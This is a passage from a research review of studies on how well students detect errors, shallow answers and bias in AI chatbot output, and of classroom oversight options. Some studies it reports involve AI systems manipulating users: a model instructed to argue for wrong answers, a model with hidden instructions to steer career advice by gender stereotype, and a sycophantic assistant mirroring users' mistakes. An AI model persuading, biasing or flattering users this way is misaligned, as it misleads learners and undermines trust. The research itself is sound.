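In a quasi-experimental study of learners using a chatbot that made errors, they had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made none. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the gap in scores suggests that most were misled. Because the researchers didn't fully control who was in which group, other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

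Learners with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Errors lowered practice scores most among women and among people who knew less statistics at the start. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often. Li suggests that teachers might withhold such chatbots while students are first learning a concept and introduce them later for revision.

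### Shallow answers in a science class

Younger students have trouble judging even answers that aren't false. In *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 investigated six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, and rated how useful each answer was. The researchers separately sorted the answers into good ones, which explained a mechanism or helped the pupil reason, and poor ones, which were vague, circular or isolated facts. The pupils rated 75.9% of the good answers and 71.4% of the poor ones as useful.

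Abdelghani and colleagues summarised this with a measure called d′ (d-prime), which separates a person's ability to tell good from bad from a general tendency to say yes. If H is the share of good answers a pupil accepts and F is the share of poor ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. A pupil who accepts good and poor answers equally often scores 0, however trusting or suspicious she is. The pupils' average was 0.07, which is no better than chance.

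This result may slightly understate how many pupils noticed that an answer was poor. The researchers counted the middle of three ratings as "useful", although its wording described an answer as general or incomplete, which is a fair description of a poor answer.

The pupils' behaviour is harder to excuse, because only 14 of the 63 asked any follow-up questions. Even when they correctly rated an answer as unsatisfactory, they followed it up just 31.8% of the time. On average they solved 51% of the tasks, though ChatGPT could have helped them solve all of them with good questions and enough follow-up. The study tested pupils on shallow answers rather than false ones, so it can't show how often they would believe a wrong fact. But pupils who stop after one vague answer have little chance of discovering when an answer is wrong.

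### Engineering students do better

The best results come from *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), a study of 38 engineering students at Duke University. Deutsch and Oca showed the students four physics solutions written by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The errors were GPT-5.1's own, on questions it got wrong in most of 100 attempts.

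The students accepted a wrong solution in only 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) but rejected a correct one in 16 of 76 (21.1%), so if anything they were too suspicious. Their pooled answers give a d′ of about 2.2, compared with 0.07 for the French pupils.

Deutsch and Oca also found that students who used AI more often judged the solutions less accurately (a correlation of −0.36). The accuracy score counted both accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. The heavy users may therefore have been worse at recognising correct solutions, rather than more likely to trust wrong ones.

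Power engineering students had more trouble finding errors in a longer solution. *VArsity* (2025) describes a class of 30 who had to find three errors in ChatGPT o1's solution to a problem. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%. One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's output, got the same wrong answer, and then didn't know how to proceed.

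When students rate AI answers as they work, they report very few serious errors. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice software engineering students rated 790 of 962 AI outputs (82.2%) as perfect and only five as containing major hallucinations. These are the students' own opinions, and the outputs may have been good. The students were also more confident in their ratings when they found no flaws, which is worrying only if they missed some.

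### A field study that seems to disagree

Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, concluded that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT and more often went wrong by ignoring it. In autumn 2023, they replaced the human peers in a university's group study sessions with GPT-4 for 30 minutes. Of the 216 students assigned to it, 182 used it on at least one quiz problem, in subjects from physics to public health. Another model, GPT-4o, then labelled each of the 315 conversations by whether ChatGPT's advice was right, whether it addressed the question, and whether the student followed it. Teaching assistants graded the final answers.

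| ChatGPT's advice | Followed, answer right | Followed, answer wrong | Ignored, answer right | Ignored, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Right but off the point | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

Students ignored good advice and got the problem wrong in 46 conversations, but went wrong by following wrong or irrelevant advice in only 14. Zheng and colleagues based their conclusion on this comparison, which overlooks how often each mistake was possible. ChatGPT gave right and relevant advice in 212 conversations and wrong advice in 56. Students ignored the good advice and failed in 22% of the first group, almost the same as the 23% of the second group in which they followed the wrong advice and failed.

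Students followed wrong advice in 30 of 56 conversations (54%) and right, relevant advice 62% of the time. The 54% is close to the 52.1% of wrong answers that Estonian students accepted in a separate experiment. The difference between 54% and 62% is small enough to be chance, and it gives a d′ (a measure of how well students told right advice from wrong) of only 0.2, so the study is weak evidence that they could tell when ChatGPT was wrong. It is good evidence of under-reliance, since students ignored more than a third of the advice that would have helped them.

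The table also depends on GPT-4o's labels, which agreed with human experts on a little over 85% of a small sample. Some of the 56 conversations labeled wrong may therefore have contained right advice. That could help explain why 17 of the 30 students who followed advice labeled wrong still got the right answer.

### Why the results differ

Planted errors are probably harder to spot than most natural ones, and they do more harm. Li's team made each error relevant to what the learner was studying, so anyone who believed it was likely to get the next problem wrong. A chatbot's natural errors vary more. In one of the 2023 conversations, ChatGPT gave two answers to the same calculation, first −617.00 and then −618.67. A student could notice that contradiction without knowing any maths.

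The Duke students probably caught more errors because they had taken the relevant physics courses and had nothing to do except judge. Li's participants were trying to learn statistics and solve problems while monitoring their teacher. The type of error can't fully explain the difference, because the Duke students caught natural errors that were not at all obvious. Nor can the instruction to look for errors, because Li's team also asked for reports and paid for them.

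Students' background also matters in the field study. ChatGPT was less than a year old in autumn 2023, and the students had worked with human peers for eight weeks before ChatGPT replaced those peers. Nearly half of those who tried it used it for only one problem. Students in 2026 use AI much more and have seen it succeed much more often, so they may ignore it less. It is unclear whether experience makes them better at catching errors, because more experienced chatbot users did better in Li's study but heavier users did worse in the Duke study.

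Experiments also usually include many errors, because researchers need enough of them to count. Seeing so many may make learners more wary, as it seems to have done in Steinbach's maths experiment.

### What makes students accept wrong answers

Confident wording is one reason students miss wrong answers. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, note that most public chatbots sound confident and eloquent even when they are making things up. In a follow-up experiment, learners adopted fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers when it always expressed uncertainty. Shorter responses also helped learners detect errors in logic, which suggests that a long, fluent explanation can make a faulty step harder to notice.

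A friendly tone has a similar effect. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 adults six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half the time. One version was neutral, and the other gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" When the answer was wrong, people agreed with the friendly version more often than with the neutral one. The participants' average age was 46, so teenagers may not respond the same way.

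Another cause is that learners may not know enough about a subject to spot an error. Li's participants often compared a response with what they already knew, and saw no need to check it further if nothing clashed. But a beginner may know nothing that contradicts the error, or may hold the same misconception. Students' own accounts fit this explanation. According to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), they catch obvious errors in familiar areas but miss subtle ones in unfamiliar areas, where they need the most help.

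The French pupils who reported more prior knowledge were worse at telling good answers from poor ones, as were those with more positive attitudes towards AI.

Checking also takes effort. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against its benefits, usually without realizing it. Yazan and colleagues made checking very easy by adding a button beside the chatbot that opened Google results for the question, but participants still over-relied on the chatbot. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, depending more on how much they trusted chatbots in general than on the particular answer. Visiting ordinary websites didn't predict higher accuracy, although consulting another AI tool did. The researchers had chosen questions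 on which sources conflict, so an ordinary search often led to the same mistake.

The evidence on low self-confidence is mixed. Pitts and colleagues gave 50 computing students 14 programming problems and an AI assistant whose advice was deliberately wrong on six of them. They compared each student's traits with three measures of reliance.

| Measured before the task | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
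|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own programming | 0.33 | No clear link | −0.31 |
| Programming knowledge | 0.37 | No clear link | −0.44 |
| Enjoyment of thinking problems through | 0.37 | No clear link | −0.31 |
| Knowledge of AI | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |

The numbers are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Confident and knowledgeable students relied on the assistant more appropriately, but apparently mainly because they rejected less of its good advice. No trait measured beforehand clearly predicted who would accept bad advice. With only 50 students, a correlation weaker than about 0.28 wouldn't have been statistically significant, so the researchers could have missed modest links.

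Over-reliance did correlate with trust in the assistant after the task (0.44) and satisfaction with it (0.35). Pitts and colleagues describe a possible "false-confidence loop", in which each suggestion a student accepts makes her trust the next one more. That may happen, but the correlation could also have a simpler explanation, since a student who didn't notice that six pieces of advice were wrong would naturally finish the session pleased with the assistant.

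The link between self-doubt and being persuaded by AI is clearer when students doubt a particular answer than when they doubt their general ability. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked undergraduates 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. For every 10 points of initial confidence students had in their own answer, on a scale of 0 to 100, the odds that the model would change their minds were about 11% lower.

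In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question the student had felt very unsure of. The model still persuaded 61% of the students who had already heard it argue for four wrong answers in a row and had seen the correct answer each time. Undetected errors may also worsen this problem over time, because Li's first study found that they lowered learners' belief in their own ability.

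A school's endorsement of an AI tool probably increases students' trust in it, but the evidence is indirect. Jones and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people rely more on a message when they believe its source is credible, and most students see their school as credible. None of these studies compared the same tool with and without a school's approval. Students in the field study got ChatGPT through an official university programme but followed its advice in only about half of their conversations, which suggests that a school's approval doesn't lead students to follow everything a tool tells them.

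### When does checking pay?

Accepting an answer without checking it can sometimes be reasonable. Students don't check every sentence in a textbook, and they would learn very slowly if they did. Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how likely the tool is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do.

Suppose a check takes c minutes, the tool is wrong with probability p, and a check exposes an error with probability d. Let L be the cost of an undetected error, measured in minutes of lost or wasted work. A check saves p × d × L minutes on average, so it pays when

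p > c ÷ (d × L).

The next table applies this rule to four cases, with invented but plausible numbers.

| What the student wants | Time to check | Cost of an undetected error | Chance the check exposes it | Checking pays if the tool is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moon count for a poster | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 80% | 25% of the time |
| A step in maths homework | 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 80% | 8.3% of the time |
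| A rule to use in an exam | 5 minutes | 5 hours | 50% | 3.3% of the time |
| A source to cite in an essay | 1 minute | 1 hour | 95% | 1.8% of the time |

If a tool is wrong 0.1% of the time, none of these checks is worth doing. At 7%, the student should check the exam rule and the essay source but can skip the other two. Checking all 3,600 answers she gets in a year, at two minutes each, would take 120 hours at either error rate. If the checks expose 80% of errors, she would spend about 36 minutes per error found at the 7% rate and about 42 hours at the 0.1% rate.

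A student trusts a tool too much when she skips a check that she would make if she knew the tool's true error rate. A single accepted error doesn't prove over-trust, because a student who sensibly skips the check on a very accurate tool will still occasionally be wrong. The high rates of over-reliance in experiments may also partly reflect habits that work well enough with more accurate tools. Half of the answers in Yazan's study were wrong, and few people would have expected that from a chatbot they use every day.

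A beginner has no good way to estimate p in the formula, because she remembers only the errors she noticed. If she notices 15% of errors, the rate at which Li's learners reported them, a tool that is wrong 10% of the time will seem wrong only 1.5% of the time. She will then skip the homework check, although it would be worth doing. Even a tool that is wrong half the time will seem wrong only 7.5% of the time, still below the 8.3% threshold.

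In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants learned how reliable a model was only when they were told the right answers afterwards. With this feedback, a model that had been consistently right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had been consistently wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. (The 21% is lower than the 61% in the first experiment, probably because later experiments ended on a question the participant felt sure about.) Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the model that had been right and 48% for the one that had been wrong, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

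These models were instructed to persuade, which a school tutor wouldn't be, so the percentages may not apply to classrooms, but the need for feedback probably does. A student with an answer key could estimate a tool's error rate quite well. If she checked 35 of its answers on a topic and all were right, she could be about 95% confident that its error rate on that topic was below 8.3%. But homework often comes back days later with one mark for the whole piece, so she can't tell which of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

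Even an accurate average error rate can mislead a student. In the Munich exam, GPT-4's feedback was wrong four times as often when the student's answer was wrong as when it was right. A student who has misunderstood the topic faces the higher rate, but she doesn't realize this because she doesn't know that she has misunderstood.

### Outdated and biased answers

None of these experiments gave students outdated answers and measured how many they accepted. There are reasons to expect a high number. Li's learners checked a response when it clashed with what they knew, but an outdated answer may match what a student learned two years ago or what is still in her textbook. If she does search, she may find old pages that agree with it.

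The nearest evidence is a single case from *Conversations over Clicks* (2025), in which a researcher kept a journal while using a chatbot to look for information. The chatbot gave its knowledge cutoff as December 2022, when it was actually December 2023, and the researcher believed it. Most of its information dated from 2019 to 2021. The researcher realised something was wrong only later, after finding a few details that could only have come from 2023. If those details had been as old as the rest, the researcher might not have noticed the error.

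Yazan and colleagues almost tested outdated answers by accident. Three of their six questions had answers that could change, and they monitored all three during the experiment. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during data collection and became Guyana soon afterwards. But the wrong answer they gave participants was French Guiana, so the study measured belief in an answer that had never been correct.

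*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) is a direct experiment on biased answers. In it, 123 undergraduates each wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate. Each student got one biography from a pair that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote without AI, and some had help from a Llama model instructed to ignore gender stereotypes. The others used the same model with hidden instructions to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones. The researchers counted a job as stereotyped if more than 60% of the Americans who do it share the graduate's gender.

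| Help with writing | Plans that recommended a stereotyped job |
|---|---|
| No AI | 18 of 40 (45.0%) |
| Neutral assistant | 16 of 41 (39.0%) |
| Biased assistant | 30 of 42 (71.4%) |

The effect was strongest in plans for women. With the biased assistant, 70% of these plans recommended a typically female job, compared with 15% with the neutral one. Students who used the biased assistant also described women as less independent and ambitious, while their descriptions of men hardly changed.

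None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual. They rated its influence on their career recommendations at 3.5 out of 5, slightly below the neutral group's 3.7. Most were close to graduating and thinking about their own careers, so they didn't lack relevant knowledge. But each student saw only one biography and so, as with biased essay feedback, had nothing to compare the assistant's suggestions with.

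Hossain and colleagues deliberately made the bias strong, so the experiment doesn't show how much bias students absorb from an ordinary chatbot. The neutral assistant also differed from an ordinary chatbot because it was instructed to avoid stereotypes. It still led students to recommend typically male jobs for 60% of the women and 62% of the men, and none of the students who used it noticed anything unusual.

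## Can students be taught to check AI answers, or tools designed to encourage it?

Students can learn to question AI answers, but teaching them which ones to question is harder. Short texts and general warnings mostly seem to make students more suspicious of all AI answers. Hands-on practice looks more promising, though nobody has yet shown that it helps students catch outdated or biased answers. The case for oversight depends partly on how well students can learn to check answers, because those who check well need less supervision.

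### A four-minute text and a two-hour workshop

The simplest lesson is a text for students to read. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested this with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. First, 19 students chosen at random spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT predicts text, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a brief introduction. All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles meant for pupils four or five years younger, each shown with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong.

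Overall, the students accepted 52.1% of the wrong solutions. Those who read the longer text accepted 48.7%, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The longer text had a clearer effect on how students judged the right solutions. Its readers rejected 37% of them, compared with 19% in the other group.

The experiment had too few students to rule out a useful effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in accepted errors runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

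*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop that used practice instead of reading. Students aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school learned how language models generate text and how they fail, then worked with a chatbot in small groups. Each group got a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and improved the prompt if necessary.

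Two days later, the students solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually a small version of GPT-4o. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The analysis covers 116 students, 76 who attended the workshop and 40 who didn't.

| What students did | Without the teaching | With the teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia: accepted a wrong solution | 55.9% | 48.7% |
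| Estonia: accepted a right solution | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| France: accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| France: accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| France: asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

The Estonian students became more reluctant to accept anything, while the French students mainly became more reluctant to accept bad prompts. The ability to tell good from bad, measured by d′ (where 0 means no ability), fell from 0.73 to 0.37 among the Estonian students and rose from 0.38 to 0.62 among the French students, but neither change is large enough to rule out chance. There is firmer evidence that the workshop affected how students judged the chatbot's answers, since those who attended were more sensitive to whether the prompt was good. Their final work also scored modestly higher.

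When a tool is usually right, extra suspicion can lead students to reject many right answers for each wrong one they catch. Suppose the Estonian rates held for a tool that is wrong 7% of the time, as in the Munich exam. Over 1,000 answers, the students who read the longer text would accept about 5 fewer wrong answers and reject about 165 more right ones. Real students would probably reject far fewer answers from such a reliable tool, and a needless rejection may waste only a few minutes, but 33 needless rejections for each error avoided is a poor trade-off.

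The design of the Estonian experiment may exaggerate the problem. Students were first asked whether they would use ChatGPT's solution. Only those who said no could choose an answer themselves, and the list they chose from left out ChatGPT's answer. A student who had just read about using ChatGPT wisely might have said no to work the puzzle out alone, reached the same answer as ChatGPT, and found it missing from the list.

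Rejecting a wrong solution also did little to help the students find the right answer. Of the 69 times they rejected one, they then chose the right answer 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options.

The French study had more students but weaker controls. Clerc and colleagues worked in one school and assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so differences between the classes could explain part of the result. They also left out 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the problem session.

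More importantly, the French study measured how well students questioned a chatbot. It didn't measure whether they checked facts against outside sources. A student could learn everything the workshop taught, write a clear prompt about Saturn's moons, ask a good follow-up question and still put 274 on her poster without checking it.

A larger trial, *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026), comes closer to testing what schools need to know. It randomly assigned 24 classes in Chongqing, China, with 480 vocational students in total. Some classes spent four weekly sessions practising a decision-making routine, with prompts that became shorter each week. Students who had used AI in the sessions later judged ten pieces of AI advice, some sound and others with factual errors or missing information. The registry entry lists no results, and Xiong registered the trial only after it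 had finished.

### Showing students the errors

Many US schools now teach AI literacy, which covers how AI tools work, how they fail and how to judge their output. They do this partly by showing students the failures. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes a training session for teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff of the organisation AI for Education, asked an AI tool to create a map of the world. It labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa". Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants to keep children from over-trusting these tools.

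The 50,000-student Charleston district is also giving its middle and high schoolers a course on AI. In one scenario, a student asks a chatbot for help with a research paper and gets studies that don't exist. The course advises students to "always verify" facts from AI. Ray Knauer, a high school teacher who attended the training, plans to discuss examples of bias and hallucination in class, and wants to do so without scaring students away from AI or encouraging them to rush to use it. Utah's AI education specialist led training for more than 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of the state's total.

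The map is memorable, but there is little reason to think it teaches students to catch the errors that matter. Anyone who knows how to spell Mali can see the mistake, so a student might reasonably conclude that AI errors are funny and obvious, when the ones that mislead her will look like right answers. The lesson also depends on an image generator that can't spell, and a newer one that draws a perfect map would suggest to the class that AI can be trusted. A better demonstration would use a wrong answer that half the class believes, such as the guitar tuning in reverse order, and let students find out why it is wrong.

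Students are also unlikely to follow the advice to "always verify", since checking every answer could take 120 hours a year. They need to know which answers are worth checking.

Some students seem to work out their own rule for when to use AI. For *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, Sivenas (2025) gave 109 Greek sixteen-year-olds eight hours of lessons, including tasks designed to make ChatGPT-5 hallucinate. In interviews with 36 of them afterwards, many said they now used AI only for subjects they already knew, where they could verify the answers. Sivenas calls this "epistemic safeguarding".

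That is more discerning than distrusting everything, but it means giving up the tool on the topics where a student has most to learn, so the students who know least have to give it up most often. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), by contrast, a tutor checked AI study materials before releasing them, and the weakest students benefited most. The Greek study also had no control group, and students' accounts of their habits in interviews may not match what they do under deadline pressure.

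### Leaving the answer to check it

Schools most often borrow a checking method called lateral reading, which means leaving a text to check it against other sources. Professional fact-checkers do this by opening new browser tabs instead of studying the original page more closely. The method suits AI answers because, as the University of Maryland's *Assess Content* explains, a chatbot's text has no author or source whose credibility a student could judge in the usual way. A Kalamazoo College library guide recommends first splitting the answer into separate claims, then checking each one, since some may be true and others false.

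Suppose a chatbot tells a student that Saturn has 274 moons. She opens a new tab and searches for "number of moons of Saturn 2026", leaving out 274 because including it would favor pages that repeat it. One NASA page gives 274, and if she stops there, she will think she has confirmed the answer. Another NASA page gives 146, so at least one of the two is out of date, and she can't tell which from NASA's reputation. She then checks the dates and finds that the most recently updated page, from the German Aerospace Center, gives 293. Because the count keeps rising, 293 is the best guess, and a quick news search for the latest discoveries would support it.

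Students need a different kind of search to spot a slanted answer. Suppose a student asks which writers turned American colonists against Britain, and the chatbot names Thomas Paine, Samuel Adams and John Dickinson. She looks up each man and finds that all three claims are true, but her searches mostly bring up pages about those three. To find writers the chatbot left out, she has to search for her original question and compare the lists she finds with the chatbot's. A museum page or a textbook chapter may include the playwright Mercy Otis Warren, and the student can then check whether other names are missing too.

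This check is less dependable than the one for moons. The student sees no conflicting number, so she has to suspect that people are missing from the list before she sees any sign of it. And if most web pages leave out the same people as the training data, they will seem to confirm the chatbot's list.

Some lessons already apply lateral reading to AI. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute lesson from Stanford, and Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* has students investigate a chatbot's claims. But no published trial seems to have taught students lateral reading and then tested them on AI answers. Trials with other material give, at best, modest reason to hope that such lessons would work.

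In the largest school trial, Martini, Floris and colleagues had 2,288 students in northern Italy judge Instagram posts about science, half of them false or misleading (*The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*). They randomly assigned classes to watch one of three videos first, or no video. A 21-minute video on lateral reading produced no detectable gain in average accuracy. The video encouraged students to use the technique, and students who said they had used it judged posts more accurately, but too few took it up to raise the average.

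Another of the videos explained common tricks of misinformation, such as emotional language and conspiracy theories. Students who watched it got better at rejecting false posts but worse at accepting true ones, so it made them more suspicious without improving their discernment. Students were already too suspicious without it, as the group that saw no video rated only 32% of the scientifically sound posts as valid.

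Any gains from such lessons also tend to be short-lived. In *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a trial with 2,666 German adults, training in lateral reading or searching for specific claims brought small improvements, some too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, the trained groups no longer clearly differed from the control group. There was no sign that the training backfired. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) reports that short lessons had no long-term effect on how well 459 Swedish students told credible news from misleading news. Schools that want the habit to last will probably have to practise it repeatedly in ordinary subjects, which leaves less time for other material.

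### When checking fails

Students can check an AI answer and still fail to spot an error. *Beyond checking* (Wei and Shang, 2026), a review of studies in higher education, describes a study in which 15 students worked on tasks containing plausible falsehoods from ChatGPT. Seven failed one of the tasks despite checking with the chatbot or outside sources. The sample is tiny, but most of the other evidence is even weaker because it only records whether students say they check. None of the 14 main studies in the review measured both whether a check succeeded and whether the student then relied on the answer appropriately.

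Surveys of students' habits can look too reassuring. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verification, but they reported less growth in their ability to judge whether an answer was accurate. One student asked the chatbot for a link to each paper and checked that the paper existed, which is a good test for fabricated sources. Another treated agreement between different AI responses as checking. That is a poor test for outdated or biased answers, because models trained on similar web pages can share the same outdated fact or omission.

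Asking the same chatbot again is an even weaker check because, as Wei and Shang point out, it may reproduce the unsupported claim. The chatbot can also repeat the student's own mistakes. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people to rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People with worse initial rankings got worse advice, apparently because the assistant mirrored their reasoning instead of correcting it, a tendency called sycophancy. Training in prompt writing reduced the mirroring but didn't end it. A student who wants a second opinion should therefore ask a fresh question without including her own answer.

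Knowing about AI seems to help people remember to check its answers. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people with higher AI literacy reported suspending their judgement less and checking more. AI literacy had no clear direct link with harmful over-reliance once the researchers accounted for vigilance and related attitudes. It may still help by making people more vigilant, but the evidence is correlational and can't show that teaching AI literacy would reduce errors.

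### Building doubt into the tool

Teaching works only if students remember it at the right moment, so some researchers have tried changing the tool instead. The simplest change is a warning. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief) tested one with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were learning to solve pairs of equations. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave them hints. Randomly chosen students saw a message saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw a message asking them only to read his guidance carefully.

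The warned students asked for 1.09 hints per step, and the other group asked for 0.75. Both groups made errors at about the same rate and took about as long. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made students more reflective or more aware of their own uncertainty. That is possible, but if the warning made students sceptical of the fox, it is odd that they asked him for more help.

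The result is also fairly weak, since a difference this size would appear by chance about one time in fifty and the researchers tested three measures. Maddox's hints were always right, because the researchers had written them in advance, so the experiment couldn't show whether a warning helps students catch errors. It also couldn't show an effect on learning, because many students missed the final test when classes were cancelled.

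The follow-up experiment by Li and colleagues used a chatbot that did make mistakes. Its shorter replies helped learners detect errors in logic but didn't lead them to consult other sources more. The better detection looks like a real but narrow gain in discernment, because an outdated moon count involves no faulty logic and can appear in a short reply as easily as in a long one.

When a chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on what they learned were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that such messages need to be more credible, and that designers must keep learners engaged even when they stop using the chatbot.

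Constant doubt has a basic weakness, which a little probability makes clear. Let p be the share of a tool's answers that are wrong, a the share of wrong answers that come with an expression of doubt, and b the share of right answers that do. When a student sees doubt, the chance that the answer is wrong is

p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

If the tool expresses doubt every time, a and b are both 1 and the formula gives p, the error rate the student started with. The message may remind her that errors exist, but it can't help her decide which answer to check.

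Flagging only some answers as uncertain could work much better. Suppose a tool is wrong 7% of the time and flags 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Flagged answers are then wrong 31% of the time, and unflagged ones only 3%. A student who checks only the flagged answers makes 486 checks a year instead of 3,600, which takes about 16 hours instead of 120. If she catches the error in 80% of the wrong answers she checks, she finds about 121 of the year's 252 errors.

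These numbers are invented, and they would be hardest for a real tool to match on outdated answers. In the small models that Elbadry's team tested, the usual confidence measures were hardly better than chance at detecting facts that had changed. A tool built on them would flag right and wrong answers almost equally often, which would help students little more than the constant warning. The team's probe of the models' internal states might give a more useful signal, but nobody seems to have tested it with students.

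### Teaching where a model fails

Another approach is to tell people which kinds of question a model gets wrong. Earlier researchers had tried this with GPT-3.5 and found that it didn't make people more accurate. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They judged each type of question by two measures:

- coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fall in that type
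- error ratio, the number of wrong answers in that type divided by the number of right ones

For example, if a model makes 100 errors in total and gets 20 of 40 fraction problems wrong, fractions have a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 1. A pattern is worth teaching if both numbers are high. If coverage is low, students will seldom need the rule they learn, and if the error ratio is low, they will reject many right answers.

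Stringham and colleagues searched a set of 4,900 school maths problems, covering 49 curriculum standards, for standards on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, but the stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A student who learned to avoid that one topic would still face nearly 89% of GPT-4o's errors. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may become too scattered for students to be taught where to expect them, at least with categories like these. Automatic methods for finding such patterns gave mixed results.

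The teaching itself seems to work better than the earlier study suggested. Stringham and colleagues measured in a user study whether people could predict when a model would fail. Teaching improved those predictions but still didn't make people's final answers more accurate. One reason may be that a person can rightly distrust the model but be unable to solve the problem, as happened with most of the wrong puzzle solutions that the Estonian students rejected.

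This measure comes closest of those here to teaching discernment, because it gives people a reason to doubt some answers and accept others. It may work particularly well for outdated answers, since teachers can identify which kinds of fact change often without an algorithm, and a student who knows them can decide what to check before reading the answer. A list of topics wouldn't help her anticipate biased feedback in the same way, because it can appear in comments on any essay.

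## What forms of human oversight have been proposed for classrooms?

Proposals for human oversight of AI learning tools differ mainly in when the oversight happens. A supervisor can check a tool before students get it, watch or approve its replies while students use it, or review the replies afterwards. The timing determines what the supervisor sees, and so which of the four kinds of wrong answer (outdated, biased, fabricated or badly reasoned) they could catch.

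| Who acts | What they see | What they can stop | What they could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| District staff vetting a tool | Its answers to test questions | The whole tool | All four kinds, if the tests look for them |
| A teacher choosing subjects and ages | The topic and the stated cutoff date | Use for that topic or age group | Mostly outdated answers, by avoiding topics that change |
| A tutor approving each message | One draft reply and the conversation | That reply | Bad reasoning, and false facts the tutor knows or looks up |
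| A teacher watching a dashboard | Alerts and summaries | A student's session | Very little, unless it shows the replies |
| A teacher in the room | The students and some of their screens | A student's session | Whatever the teacher happens to read |
| A reviewer of saved conversations | Many past replies | Repeats of the same error | All four kinds, including bias across many students |

The last column assumes a careful supervisor with enough time, so it shows the most that each arrangement could achieve.

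### Before students use the tool

Vetting can keep a bad tool out of a school. Education Week (2026) describes a checklist for buying and evaluating AI from the Southern Regional Education Board, a consortium of 16 US states. Leslie Eaves, who co-led the board's AI commission, advises districts to let adults test a tool before any student uses it. Eaves also wants teachers to review AI-written material before they bring it into class.

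Confirming that a tool rarely makes errors takes a lot of testing. A tester who asks n questions and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate on similar questions is below 3 ÷ n. At that confidence level, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 correct answers. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000, or 100 hours of work at two minutes each. The result no longer applies once the developer changes the model. For this reason, the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for England, calls on suppliers to test each new version before release.

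Vetting is also the best time for a district to audit a tool for bias. The district could submit the same essay under many different labels, as Tan and colleagues did, and compare the replies.

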